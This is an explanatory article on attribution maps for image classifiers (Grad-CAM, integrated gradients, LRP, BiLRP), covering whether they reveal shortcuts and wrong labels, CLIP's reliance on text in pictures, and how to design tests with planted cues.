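# Attribution methods for image classifiers and whether their visual explanations reveal model errors

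## Attribution maps and the kinds of error they might reveal

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as cat or dog. Most modern classifiers are deep neural networks. Their behaviour depends on millions of numbers, the weights, which an automatic training procedure sets, and nobody can tell by reading the weights why a particular picture came out as a cat. An attribution map is a partial answer to that question: an array that gives each pixel or region of the picture a number for its part in the classifier's output. Researchers usually lay the array over the picture in colour, as a heatmap, and the salient region is the part of the picture with the highest values. (Many authors write "saliency map" for the same thing.)

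Engineers and doctors use these maps to check classifiers, hoping that a heatmap that highlights the wrong part of an image will alert them to a problem. Whether that hope is reasonable depends a good deal on the kind of error.

### How a classifier gets from pixels to a prediction

A picture enters the network as a grid of numbers. VGG-16, an older network used in many attribution experiments, takes in 224 × 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. The numbers pass through a sequence of layers, each of which computes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and applies a simple nonlinear function to them, often one that replaces negative values with zero. In a convolutional network, a common design for images, each layer outputs a stack of feature maps, which are grids that each record how strongly one visual pattern is present at each position. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju,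 Cogswell and colleagues (2016) expect the last convolutional layers to offer the best compromise between meaning and position, because the units there respond to things like object parts and the grid, though only 14 × 14 cells in VGG-16, still preserves roughly where each part lies.

The final layers combine the feature maps into one number per class, the class score. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) describes this score as the amount of evidence for or against the class. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the model predicts the class with the highest score.

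Training repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to reduce the mismatch between its predictions and the pictures' labels. A label doesn't include the reason a picture belongs to its class, so the network can learn any pattern that predicts the label.

An attribution map distributes an image's score for one class over its pixels. In the simplest account that Samek and colleagues give, an input receives a large value when it differs from some reference value and the score is also sensitive to it. They illustrate this with a small network that predicts the strength of concrete from its recipe. The network predicted a low strength for one sample, and the attribution showed that this was due to little cement and a below-average age, partly offset by a high quantity of blast furnace slag. Anyone who knows about concrete can check a short list like that. A photograph has tens of thousands of inputs,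 none of which means much on its own, so a person has to look at the whole pattern and judge what it covers.

The person also has to choose which class to explain. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, point out that one can explain the prediction itself, even if it is incorrect, look for evidence for another class, or ask why the output was "car" and not "truck". If a classifier labels a photograph of a cat "dog", the maps for "dog" and "cat" may have quite different salient regions, and comparing them can be instructive. But someone who does not know that the animal is a cat has no particular reason to compute the map for "cat".

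### Three things that people call an error

The simplest error is a wrong prediction on one picture, such as labelling a photograph of a husky "wolf". Maps can expose this error only if those for wrong predictions look different from those for right ones to someone who does not know the answer. For example, the salient region might be on the animal when the prediction is right and off it when the prediction is wrong. The maps need not differ in this way, because a network can confuse a husky with a wolf based on the shape of its head, and an accurate map of that mistake highlights the head. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested the idea on chest radiographs in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* and found that plausible maps did not identify the wrong findings.

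A right prediction can also rest on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, uses the example of sorting birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds really do appear in front of water more often, so a network can do well using the background alone, but it is then more likely to misclassify a landbird at the shore. Other shortcuts come from how the pictures were collected, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures.

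Accuracy on test pictures usually does not reveal a shortcut, because the test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures and contain the same regularity. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs after putting a translucent watermark on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs. On test photographs with the same imbalance, these networks reached an AUROC of 0.92. (AUROC is the chance that a network rates a random dog photograph as more likely to show a dog than a random cat photograph; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Networks trained and tested on photographs without watermarks reached 0.90. An auditor with only these two figures would pick the networks with the shortcut. The AUROC of the watermark-trained networks fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

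To expose a shortcut, a map must highlight it, and someone must recognise that the highlighted region is irrelevant to the task. That judgement depends on what the classifier is for. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that if the aim were to classify birds by habitat, the background would be the right thing to use and the bird would be the shortcut. Some shortcuts also lack a recognisable shape. If a network relies on a slight blur in the background, a map that highlights the background does not show whether the network is using the blur or the scenery.

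In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) sort bugs by whether they enter through the training data, the model's weights, or the pictures the model receives after training. Bugs in the training data include shortcuts and wrong labels, but wrong labels may not leave any mark on a map. A map can reveal a wrong label only if the map of a training picture changes when its label is wrong. Adebayo and colleagues tested this by flipping 10% of the labels in a task of telling birds from dogs, which lowered test accuracy from 94% to 88%. They then compared maps of the same picture from two networks, one that had learned its correct label and one that had learned the wrong one. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the pairs scored between 0.73 and 0.99 for all the methods they tried, so the maps would have given an auditor very little evidence of the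 wrong labels.

If a programming bug resets the weights in some layers to random values, a useful map should change drastically, but for some methods it hardly changes. An auditor may not need a map to detect this error, since a network with random top layers makes obviously absurd predictions.

### Explaining a known error and detecting an unknown one

Most published example maps explain an error that the researchers already knew about. In a typical case from *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks* (2025), a very small network had to tell the digits 4 and 9 apart. For a correctly classified 9, the salient region covered the top loop and the long stem, which is what a person would use. For a misclassified digit, the salient region had shifted, and the paper presents this as a "smoking gun". It may be one, but the researchers knew that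 the prediction was wrong before they examined the map, and a single example doesn't show how many correctly classified digits have maps with the same shift.

That missing number matters more than one might expect. Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions, 50 of them wrong, and the salient region lies off the object in 80% of the wrong predictions and 20% of the right ones. That would be a fairly good signal. But an auditor who flagged every prediction whose salient region lies off the object would flag 40 wrong predictions and 190 right ones. About five out of six flags would be false alarms, even though any of the 40 wrong predictions would make a persuasive figure in a paper.

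The same gap exists for shortcuts. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee radiographs and does not know that it relies on a hospital tag in the corner of the image. To confirm the fault with a map, she needs radiographs that contain the tag and must compute the map for the class that goes with it. Both are easy if she already suspects the tag. Otherwise she may well spend her time on radiographs without it, where she could notice the fault only if the network's maps look different from a sound network's. Adebayo and colleagues found that maps could pick up a visible tag when the experimenters knew what to look for, but none of the methods they tried conclusively revealed a shortcut unknown to the user. *Explainer Divergence Scores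 (EDS)* (2022) disputes how general this finding is and argues that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts.

An auditor looking for a shortcut has one advantage over an auditor investigating a single wrong prediction, who has only one picture to examine. A shortcut is a property of the network, so its traces can recur across hundreds of pictures, and the auditor can pool them. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, do this by dividing each picture into named segments, such as the eyes of a chihuahua, and tabulating how much influence each kind of segment has over many pictures. They report that the tables reveal reliance on backgrounds or watermarks even where performance on unfamiliar test pictures changes little.

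### Faithful maps and plausible maps

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities of explanations that people often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person. The paper is about language systems, but its argument also applies to images. An attribution map is faithful to the extent that it matches what the classifier uses, and plausible to the extent that it matches what a person expects the classifier to use.

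An attribution map can look wrong even when it accurately shows what the model relies on. In another experiment from their 2020 paper, Adebayo and colleagues pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, and trained a network on the result. When they then gave the network skies and bamboo forests with no animals in them, it still assigned 97% of the images to the class paired with that background, so it had evidently learned the backgrounds. Its maps put much of their weight on the background, which looks odd to anyone who expects a bird detector to depend on birds, but is the information an auditor needs to spot the problem.

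Suppose that another method, applied to the same network, had produced a map that highlighted the bird. This map would be plausible but unfaithful. Most people would approve of it, and the shortcut would go undetected. Some methods do have this weakness. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorise which picture had which label. Guided Backpropagation, a popular method at the time, still marked most of the strokes of a handwritten zero, much as one would expect if the network had learned to recognise zeros. Grad-CAM passed the tests in that paper, but according to *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020), an averaging step means that its maps need not reflect the places the network used.

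Nobody can therefore establish that a map is faithful by looking at it and approving of it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. Usefulness does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a text system that highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation when its output is wrong. Users would quickly learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, although the highlighting has no connection with how the system reached its output. By the same reasoning, a map could in principle help users detect wrong predictions without explaining how the model made them. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect no method to be perfectly faithful, and suggest asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

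### What maps have exposed, and why some researchers distrust them

The case for attribution maps rests on model errors they have already revealed. Samek and Müller collect several under the name "Clever Hans" predictors, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic around 1900 but was responding to its questioner's reactions. Their main example is the winning method in the PASCAL VOC object recognition competition. Heatmaps revealed that it recognised boats by the water, trains by the rails and horses by a copyright tag. Organisers and participants had overlooked the tag for years, and the method's test results did not reveal the problem. They argue that, in the extreme case, a map of a single picture can expose such a fault, whereas measuring accuracy requires a large test set.

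Sceptics reply that the same maps might have appeared if nothing had been wrong. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues noticed that the output of several methods closely resembled that of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes without using a trained network. Clark and colleagues have since tested the sceptics' objection with watermarks. They used five methods to compute maps for their networks with the watermark shortcut, for networks that had seen the watermark equally often on cats and dogs, and for networks that had never seen it. The watermarked area received about twice the average importance in all three groups. It received slightly more in the networks with the shortcut than in those with the balanced watermark, but the difference is far too small to see by eye. The experiment covers only five methods, not including Grad-CAM, and discards the sign of the attributions, so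 it doesn't show that every map is unreliable. But it undermines the inference that a network relies on the watermark because the watermark is bright on the heatmap.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. The discoveries are cases in which a map drew attention to a real fault in a network. The sceptical experiments mostly concern false alarms, in which a map suggests a fault in a sound network. A list of discoveries cannot show how often this happens, because nobody publishes the false alarms. Estimating their rate requires comparing maps of the same images from a faulty network and a sound one. Adebayo and colleagues made that comparison in 2022 and found that some maps from sound networks wrongly suggested a shortcut.

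## Choosing a task that cannot be solved by reading text

Measuring how often attribution maps reveal errors requires a classifier and a set of pictures to test the maps on. Many picture collections contain writing, such as captions, shop signs, logos, or watermarks naming a photographer or hospital. If the writing correlates with the label, a classifier can get the right answer from it without recognising the object. Heatmaps have exposed several such shortcuts, including the copyright tag on horse pictures and a watermark in Chinese characters on pictures of cartons.

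Those were real discoveries, but writing is about the easiest cue for a heatmap to expose. It is small, so a map that gives it high values has a compact bright spot. It often sits in the same corner of every picture, so the spot recurs. Viewers can also name what lies under the spot and know that it has nothing to do with horses. A method that works on such cues may still fail on a slight tint or a type of background. Writing also spoils experiments with people, because participants judging from a heatmap whether a prediction is right may read the caption instead. It is therefore better to test maps on a text-free task, meaning an image task that nobody can solve by reading text in the picture.

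### How a logo misled CLIP

Text inside pictures became a bigger problem with CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on many pictures and their accompanying texts from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which outputs a list of numbers, and training makes the numbers for a picture similar to those for its own text. Developers can then classify a picture by comparing its numbers with those for each class name, or train a small classifier on the image encoder's output. Writing inside a picture often helps match it with its text, so training rewards an encoder that recognizes writing.

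Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, examined CLIP and several other image encoders. An encoder has no class score to explain, so they explained why it treats two pictures as similar. If $\Phi_k(x)$ is the $k$-th number that the encoder outputs for picture $x$, the similarity of pictures $x$ and $x'$ is the sum of the products $\Phi_k(x)\,\Phi_k(x')$. Their method, BiLRP, builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes an output back through the network and divides it among the inputs of each layer until it reaches the pixels. BiLRP computes one such map for every output number in both pictures and multiplies them:

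$$R_{ij} = \sum_k \mathrm{LRP}_i(\Phi_k(x)) \cdot \mathrm{LRP}_j(\Phi_k(x'))$$

Here $R_{ij}$ is the joint contribution of pixel $i$ in one picture and pixel $j$ in the other. Suppose one output number is high whenever a certain logo is present. If both pictures have the logo, both maps have high values at the logo, so the product is large and BiLRP links the two logos. If only one picture has it, the factor from the other picture is close to zero and the link disappears. Two pictures of 224 × 224 pixels have about 2.5 billion pixel pairs, so Kauffmann and colleagues sum the values over larger patches and draw only the strongest links, as lines between the pictures.

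They applied this to the eight kinds of truck in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. For two pictures of garbage trucks, CLIP's lines connected the text logos in the lower left corners. The lines connected the trucks themselves for SimCLR and BarlowTwins, two encoders that learn from pictures alone by matching differently cropped and recoloured versions of the same photograph. The team then trained a small classifier on each encoder and pasted a similar logo onto all 400 test pictures. They ran a comparable test on sixteen kinds of fish, where the suspected shortcut was the presence of people. For comparison, they included a supervised network trained on ImageNet's labels.

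| Accuracy (%) | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on every picture | Fish, original | Fish, only pictures with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| BarlowTwins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Supervised network | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

CLIP's loss of 4.5 points amounts to only 18 pictures, but the classes it chose by mistake are more convincing evidence. On the pictures with the pasted logo, 55.1% of CLIP's mistakes were "garbage truck", compared with less than 15% for the other networks. If the logo had only covered part of the truck, the mistakes would not have been concentrated in one class. When the team removed the ten feature maps in an early layer that reacted most to text, CLIP scored 85.0% with and without the logo. The supervised network barely reacted to the logo, but Kauffmann and colleagues note that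 earlier work had found reliance on the garbage truck logo in supervised learning too, so training on labels alone does not guarantee that a network will ignore it.

A search for text would not have found the shortcut in the fish pictures. For some kinds of fish, ImageNet has many photographs of someone holding up the catch. BiLRP attributed the similarity between such photographs to the person, mainly the face for CLIP and the body for SimCLR and BarlowTwins. After a reweighting that weakened the connection between people and particular fish, BarlowTwins lost 7.5 points on pictures with people. SimCLR's drop is harder to interpret, because SimCLR did no better on pictures without people (78.4%), and even the supervised network lost two points. But in over 70% of their mistakes, SimCLR and BarlowTwins chose one of the six kinds of fish that most often appear with people, compared with 55%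 for the supervised network.

A fault in an encoder can spread to every classifier built on it. BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, a summary from the team's institute, explains that PubMedCLIP, a medical encoder, inherited its reliance on text from CLIP. A COVID-19 classifier built on PubMedCLIP reached 88.6% accuracy on chest radiographs. It was right about every radiograph from one large American collection but only 75.2% accurate on those from a more varied collection, where it gave a false alarm for 40% of the COVID-negative cases (10 out of 25). BiLRP attributed the similarity between pairs of COVID-positive radiographs to their annotations, which makes the annotations a plausible cause of the errors. But the two collections also differ in other ways, and the evidence that text is the cause comes only from the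 maps, not from an experiment like the one with the pasted logo.

### The parts of CLIP that pick up writing

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) later found where in the network this happens. The versions of CLIP they studied cut a picture into patches and build up a summary of it over many layers. In each layer, units called attention heads copy information from selected patches into the summary. The researchers pasted the name of a wrong class at a random position on each picture and trained a simple classifier after every layer to recover that name from the summary. Accuracy was low in the early layers, rose abruptly in the second half of the network, and exceeded 99% at the end, while information about the object itself built up gradually.

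They then ranked the heads by how much of their attention falls on a region with text and switched them off in that order, keeping a head only if switching it off did not help against pasted text. They stopped before accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by a full percentage point, having switched off at most 10.1% of the heads. In a mid-sized CLIP model, pasting wrong class names on pictures from 100 ImageNet classes lowered accuracy from about 80% to 52%, and switching off the heads raised it to 72%. Pasted text also affects medical classifiers, and it reduced the accuracy of a CLIP-based melanoma detector by up to 22%.

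Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, found such heads without class labels. Their method relies on the fact that the pictures that most activate a text-related component have little in common except writing. Averaged over five CLIP models, accuracy was 81.5% on ordinary pictures and 57.7% on pictures into which an image-editing model had inserted misleading text. Suppressing the heads they found raised average accuracy on the misleading pictures to about 76% and lowered it on ordinary pictures by one point or less, although in the worst case the largest model lost 2.9 points. Suppressing a head only when its output was unusually strong reduced that loss to 0.4 points.

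An auditor could use these methods to make a CLIP-based classifier depend less on text before testing maps on it. Some dependence would remain, since misleading words still lower the accuracy of the modified networks. Text is also only one source of error. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, looked for internal components that contributed far more than usual to a confident prediction of the wrong class. They found over 220 failure cases in four groups: ambiguous class names (a crane is a bird and a machine), compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat", writing in the picture, and other misleading regularities in the data.

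### Checking a data set for text

Four checks can tell an auditor whether text is a problem, and none of them needs an attribution map.

The first step is to run text recognition software over the whole data set and record the content and position of any writing in each picture. The next is to look through a sample of the pictures in which the software found nothing, because it can miss faint, tiny or rotated letters. The data set may contain more text than expected. Hufe and colleagues measured how strongly one of CLIP's text-related heads attended to ordinary ImageNet pictures. The pictures split into two groups, and the group with the stronger attention contained incidental writing such as watermarks and copyright tags.

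The auditor should next test whether text predicts the label, since text unrelated to the label is harmless as a training cue. The auditor can train a simple classifier on only the recognised words and their positions, and compare its accuracy with that of always guessing the most common class. Sometimes the presence of text is enough to predict the label. On the watermarked photographs of Clark and colleagues, labelling every picture with a watermark a dog and every other picture a cat would be right 80% of the time. With an encoder like CLIP, the auditor should continue even if this test finds nothing, since the encoder may have learned from other data to use text.

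The third check is to mask the text with a grey box and measure accuracy again. A fall in accuracy suggests that the classifier was using the text, but the unfamiliar box or the loss of part of the object could also cause it. Masking an equally large area elsewhere in the picture gives a baseline for these effects. If the auditor also retrains the classifier on masked pictures, some pictures without text need boxes too. Otherwise the box becomes a new shortcut, because it appears in exactly the pictures that had text.

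Finally, the auditor can paste misleading text onto the images and count the changed predictions. A wrong class name tests whether the classifier connects words with classes, as CLIP does. A logo or watermark from the data set tests whether the classifier has learned that mark, which a network can do without being able to read, just as it can learn a coloured sticker. In both cases the auditor should compare the result with that of a meaningless string of the same size. If the string changes 60 of 1,000 predictions and a wrong class name changes 210, about 150 changes are due to the word's meaning, and most of those should be to the class it names.

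Kauffmann and colleagues point out in favour of maps that their analysis required no prior suspicion and no information about where the pictures came from. This is an advantage over splitting the test data into subgroups, which only works for someone who already knows the right subgroups. It is much less of an advantage over text recognition, which doesn't require anyone to suspect a particular logo either. When a map reveals a written cue, a simple automatic search for text would usually have found it too.

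### The cues that remain

Cues that contain no words make a harder test. *The Clever Hans Mirage*, a survey, lists backgrounds, textures and secondary objects, and *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* adds the properties of medical scanners. Blur, colour and framing (how close the camera was and where the object sits in the picture) are also cues of this kind.

When a classifier relies on a colour, even a faithful map can be hard to understand. Dreyer and colleagues trained a classifier on a skin-lesion version of CLIP and found that two of its most influential internal components corresponded to red or pink backgrounds. When they added red to the test pictures, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. The classifier was evidently treating redness as a sign that a lesion was not a melanoma. A heatmap might well highlight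 the skin around the lesion, but it would not show whether the classifier was using the skin's redness, its texture or its hairs.

A worse case is a map that looks almost entirely right. Kauffmann and colleagues studied a simple program that detects manufacturing defects by measuring how far a picture is from the most similar pictures of faultless products. Its pixel maps mostly highlighted the actual defects, and the extra weight on the background was easy to overlook, so an auditor with only these maps would probably have approved the program. The team then divided the program's output among spatial frequencies, which separate coarse shapes from fine grain, as well as among pixels. Much of the background's contribution came from fine-grained noise, produced partly by the crude method used to shrink the pictures. When the team switched to a better method that smooths this noise away, the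 program missed 26% of the defects instead of 4%.

### Comparing possible tasks

A good task for testing attribution maps cannot be solved by reading text in the image, and someone knows what the right evidence looks like. Ideally, non-specialists can recognize that evidence, because studies with people need many participants. The usual candidate tasks differ considerably in how much expertise they require.

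| Task | How well the right evidence is known | Whether lay people can judge a map | Wordless cues to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | Well: field guides list marks on the bill, head and wings | Yes, with a guide to the species | Habitat, perch, framing |
| Dog breeds | Fairly well: ears, muzzle, coat and build, though breeds overlap | Mostly, except for similar breeds | People, leads, rooms |
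| Skin lesions | The place is clear, the decisive features less so | Only whether the map covers the lesion | Tint, hair, ink marks |
| Tissue slides | Specialists know it, but it may be spread over the whole picture | No | Stain colour, blur, scanner |
| Radiographs with burned-in markers removed | It varies by disease, and specialists sometimes disagree | Only gross faults, such as a highlight outside the body | Scanner, posture, tubes, traces of the removal |

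Images in all of these tasks can contain text. Photographers sign bird pictures, rulers in skin pictures have digits, and slides and radiographs have labels. All four checks are therefore necessary for every task.

Bird species seem to be the best choice for most purposes. If two species differ only in bill colour, a lay person with a field guide can check whether the salient region is on the bill or elsewhere on the bird. Dog breeds are almost as good and more familiar, but it is harder to say which part of a dog makes it a particular terrier. With skin lesions, a lay person can notice when the salient region lies outside the lesion, but a region inside it could reflect a good or a bad reason. Dreyer and colleagues, for example, regard redness as a misleading cue in the background but as possibly valid evidence of melanoma within the lesion.

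Tissue slides and radiographs matter more in practice than images of birds, and an auditor who works in a hospital should test maps on the kind of image the hospital uses. But only specialists can judge those maps, and when a map conflicts with a specialist's judgment, it may be unclear which is wrong.

Automatic outlines of objects can replace some human judgement. *Concept Regions Matter* (2026) uses a segmentation program to separate foreground from background, then sorts CLIP's predictions by which of the two each prediction's map emphasises, a method that scales to thousands of pictures. But the foreground in that work deliberately includes other prominent objects, such as a bucket, and even a perfect outline of a bird does not show which part of the bird the classifier ought to use. Outlines are therefore useful for little beyond detecting reliance on backgrounds.

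### Planting a cue to know the answer

Even on a well-chosen task, nobody knows in advance which features a trained network uses. If the attribution map for a bird highlights the tail but only the bill is listed in the field guide, the map may be unfaithful, or the network may be using a feature of the tail that the guide omits.

Experimenters get around this by planting a cue, a shortcut deliberately added to the training data. They could, for example, blur the background in 90% of the pictures of one bird species and 10% of the other. They would train one network on these pictures and a second on the same pictures with the blur equally common in both species. The blur is then a strong predictor of species only in the first network's training data. To check whether the first network learned to use the blur, they add or remove it in test pictures and count how many predictions change. They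 have to do this before judging the maps, because if the network doesn't use the blur, a map that leaves the background dark is correct.

How a correct map should look depends on the cue. For a coloured square in a corner, one can measure how much of the map's weight falls on the square. Liu and colleagues do something similar with text inside CLIP. They paste words at a known position and calculate how much the patches there contribute to each component of a head. With a blurred background, a highlight could equally be due to the scenery, so it is more useful to compare the two networks' maps of the same picture, which should differ if they reflect the blur at all.

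A heatmap can highlight a square in a corner almost as easily as a logo, so a fair test should include cues of varying difficulty, some of them spread over the picture. It should also vary how reliably the cue goes with the label. If a cue appears on every picture of one class and never on the other, a network can rely on it and ignore the object. Natural shortcuts tend to be less reliable, and a network may combine them with valid evidence. A faithful map then has to divide its values between the cue and the bird, and an experimenter who expects all the weight on the cue will mistakenly judge the map unfaithful.

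## Computing an attribution map

An auditor can choose from dozens of attribution methods, which often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean that the methods rank the inputs in the same order). They attribute much of this disagreement to different assumptions rather than error. Every method has to assume something about, for example, what it means for a pixel to be absent, and methods with different assumptions measure different things.

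In the formulas, $x$ is the picture, $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$, $f(x)$ is the class score being examined and $R_i$ is the number the map assigns to pixel $i$. The amount of computation each method needs is easiest to compare by counting passes through the network. A forward pass computes the class score from the picture. A backward pass works back from the score through the layers to compute the gradient, which is how fast the score would change with each pixel. One backward pass gives the gradient for all the pixels, so gradient-based methods tend to need little computation.

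### The plain gradient and SmoothGrad

The simplest map is the size of the gradient:

$$R_i = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Computing a gradient attribution map takes one forward and one backward pass through the classifier. A high value at a pixel means that a tiny change to that pixel would change the class score a lot.

Gradient maps of deep networks are noisy. Samek and colleagues fed VGG-16 consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell and found that the gradient of the "barbell" score changed much faster than the score itself. Two frames that look the same to a person and get nearly the same score can therefore have quite different maps.

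The gradient can also miss a feature completely. Suppose a score $f = \min(s, 1)$ rises with the amount of striped fur in the picture, $s$, until $s$ reaches 1. At $s = 2$, the gradient is zero because a slight change in the stripes has no effect, but removing the stripes would lower the score from 1 to 0. Because the gradient measures only the effect of small changes, it is a poor tool for finding out what the score depends on.

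SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging the gradients of $N$ copies of the picture, each with different random noise $\varepsilon_n$ added:

$$R_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\partial f(x+\varepsilon_n)}{\partial x_i}$$

SmoothGrad takes $N$ forward and $N$ backward passes, and the user has to choose how strong the noise should be. Sarpong and Commey point out that this average estimates the gradient of a different, smoothed model, which scores a picture by averaging the original model's scores for noisy copies of it. A clean SmoothGrad map therefore describes a slightly different classifier from the one under test, and the difference grows with the strength of the noise. Some versions average the absolute values of the gradients, and the result isn't the gradient of any model. Weak noise also doesn't help with the stripes, because $f$ is still flat at $s = 1.9$.

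### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Integrated gradients compares the picture with a reference picture, the baseline $x'$. It changes the baseline gradually into the picture and adds up the gradients on the way:

$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

For the striped fur with a baseline of $s = 0$, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half. The integral is therefore 0.5, and multiplying it by the difference of 2 gives 1, which is the amount the stripes added to the score. In general, the values of all the pixels sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, which researchers call completeness.

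A computer approximates the integral by a sum, typically with 20 to 300 steps, each requiring a forward and a backward pass. Samek and colleagues used 25 evaluations per image and computed 5.8 maps per second for VGG-16.

The total depends only on the two endpoints, but the baseline also affects how the method divides it among the features. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with $f = x_1 x_2$. If $x_1$ stands for a bird's yellow bill and $x_2$ for its wing bar, the score is 1 only when the bird has both. For such a bird, each feature receives ½ if the baseline has neither. If the baseline has the bill but no wing bar, the wing bar receives 1 and the bill 0. Both answers are correct because they explain the difference from different baselines.

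Choosing a baseline for photographs is difficult because no picture is free of content. A black picture is common, but it makes the factor $x_i - x'_i$ zero for every black pixel. If a classifier recognises a species by its black cap, the map will assign the cap zero attribution. The average of all ImageNet pictures, a uniform grey, has the same problem with grey plumage. A baseline of zeros may also be grey, because most software subtracts the average colour from a picture before passing it to the network. A heavily blurred copy of the picture avoids excluding a single colour, but it retains large patches of colour, which then receive little attribution. Another option is to average the maps over many baselines drawn from the training pictures, which takes more computation.

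The path also matters, because a half-faded bird on black is unlike anything in the training data, so the network's gradients there may be more or less arbitrary. Samek and colleagues show that if a network's only nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero, and its layers add no constants, then the gradient stays the same along the path from a baseline of zeros to the picture. The method then returns only the gradient at the picture times the pixel value, including the gradient's noise. They therefore averaged over several random starting points.

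If the attribution map is dark where the relevant feature should be, an auditor can recompute it with a baseline of a different colour. If the region becomes bright, the first baseline was suppressing its attribution.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP, which Kauffmann and colleagues applied to an encoder's output numbers, can pass a class score back to the pixels in the same way, and it needs no baseline. In the basic rule, unit $j$ with value $a_j$ and weight $w_{jk}$ to unit $k$ receives a share proportional to what it contributed:

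$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}}\, R_k$$

Suppose that unit $k$ has a relevance of 4 and receives contributions of +6 from one unit and −2 from another. The rule assigns these units shares of 6 and −2, which sum to 4. If the contributions had been +6 and −5.9, the denominator would have been 0.1 and the shares 240 and −236. The LRP-ε variant adds a small constant to the denominator to keep the shares from growing this large. The LRP-γ variant multiplies positive weights by $1+\gamma$. With $\gamma = 1$, the contributions of +6 and −2 count as 12 and −2, so the shares become 4.8 and −0.8. They still sum to 4, but the negative share, which represents evidence against the class, is less than half its previous size.

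LRP takes one forward and one backward pass. Samek and colleagues measured it at 204 maps per second for VGG-16, about 35 times as many as integrated gradients, so it is well suited to mapping every image in a data set.

The weakness of LRP is that its user has to choose a rule for every layer, and different choices give different maps. Using the basic rule throughout a ReLU network without added constants again gives the gradient times the pixel value. Experts describe the usual recipe differently. Samek and colleagues, whose group developed the method, recommend LRP-γ for the lower convolutional layers, while Sarpong and Commey place it in the upper ones. LRP also requires access to the network's internals and a rule for every type of layer in it.

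### Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

Many convolutional networks, including the widely used ResNet family, end in a very simple way. They average each of the last feature maps over all its cells, multiply the averages by weights, and add a constant called the bias. If there are $n$ cells and $A^k_i$ is the value of feature map $k$ in cell $i$, the score of class $c$ is

$$y_c = b_c + \sum_k w^c_k\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_i A^k_i$$

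A class activation map (CAM) uses the same weights but leaves out the averaging, so that each cell keeps its own value:

$$\mathrm{CAM}_i = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_i$$

Take two feature maps of 2 × 2 cells, with weights 3 and −1 and a bias of 0.5:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both feature maps have an average of 0.5, so the class score is 3 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5. The class activation map is

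$$3A^1 - A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 0 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top left cell raises the class score, and the two bottom cells lower it. Summing the formula for the map over all cells always gives $n(y_c - b_c)$, the number of cells times the difference between the score and the bias. Here the sum is 4 × (1.5 − 0.5) = 4.

So for such networks, the map rearranges the class score in space and is not a second measurement of the decision. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) also describes maps of this kind as a rearrangement of the total. The overall strength of a class activation map therefore gives no more evidence of a doubtful prediction than the class score does. The map's layout does add information, because values of 6, 0, −1 and −1 give the same score as 1, 1, 1 and 1. But the computation does not check whether the score is right, and a wrong score still produces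 a normal map.

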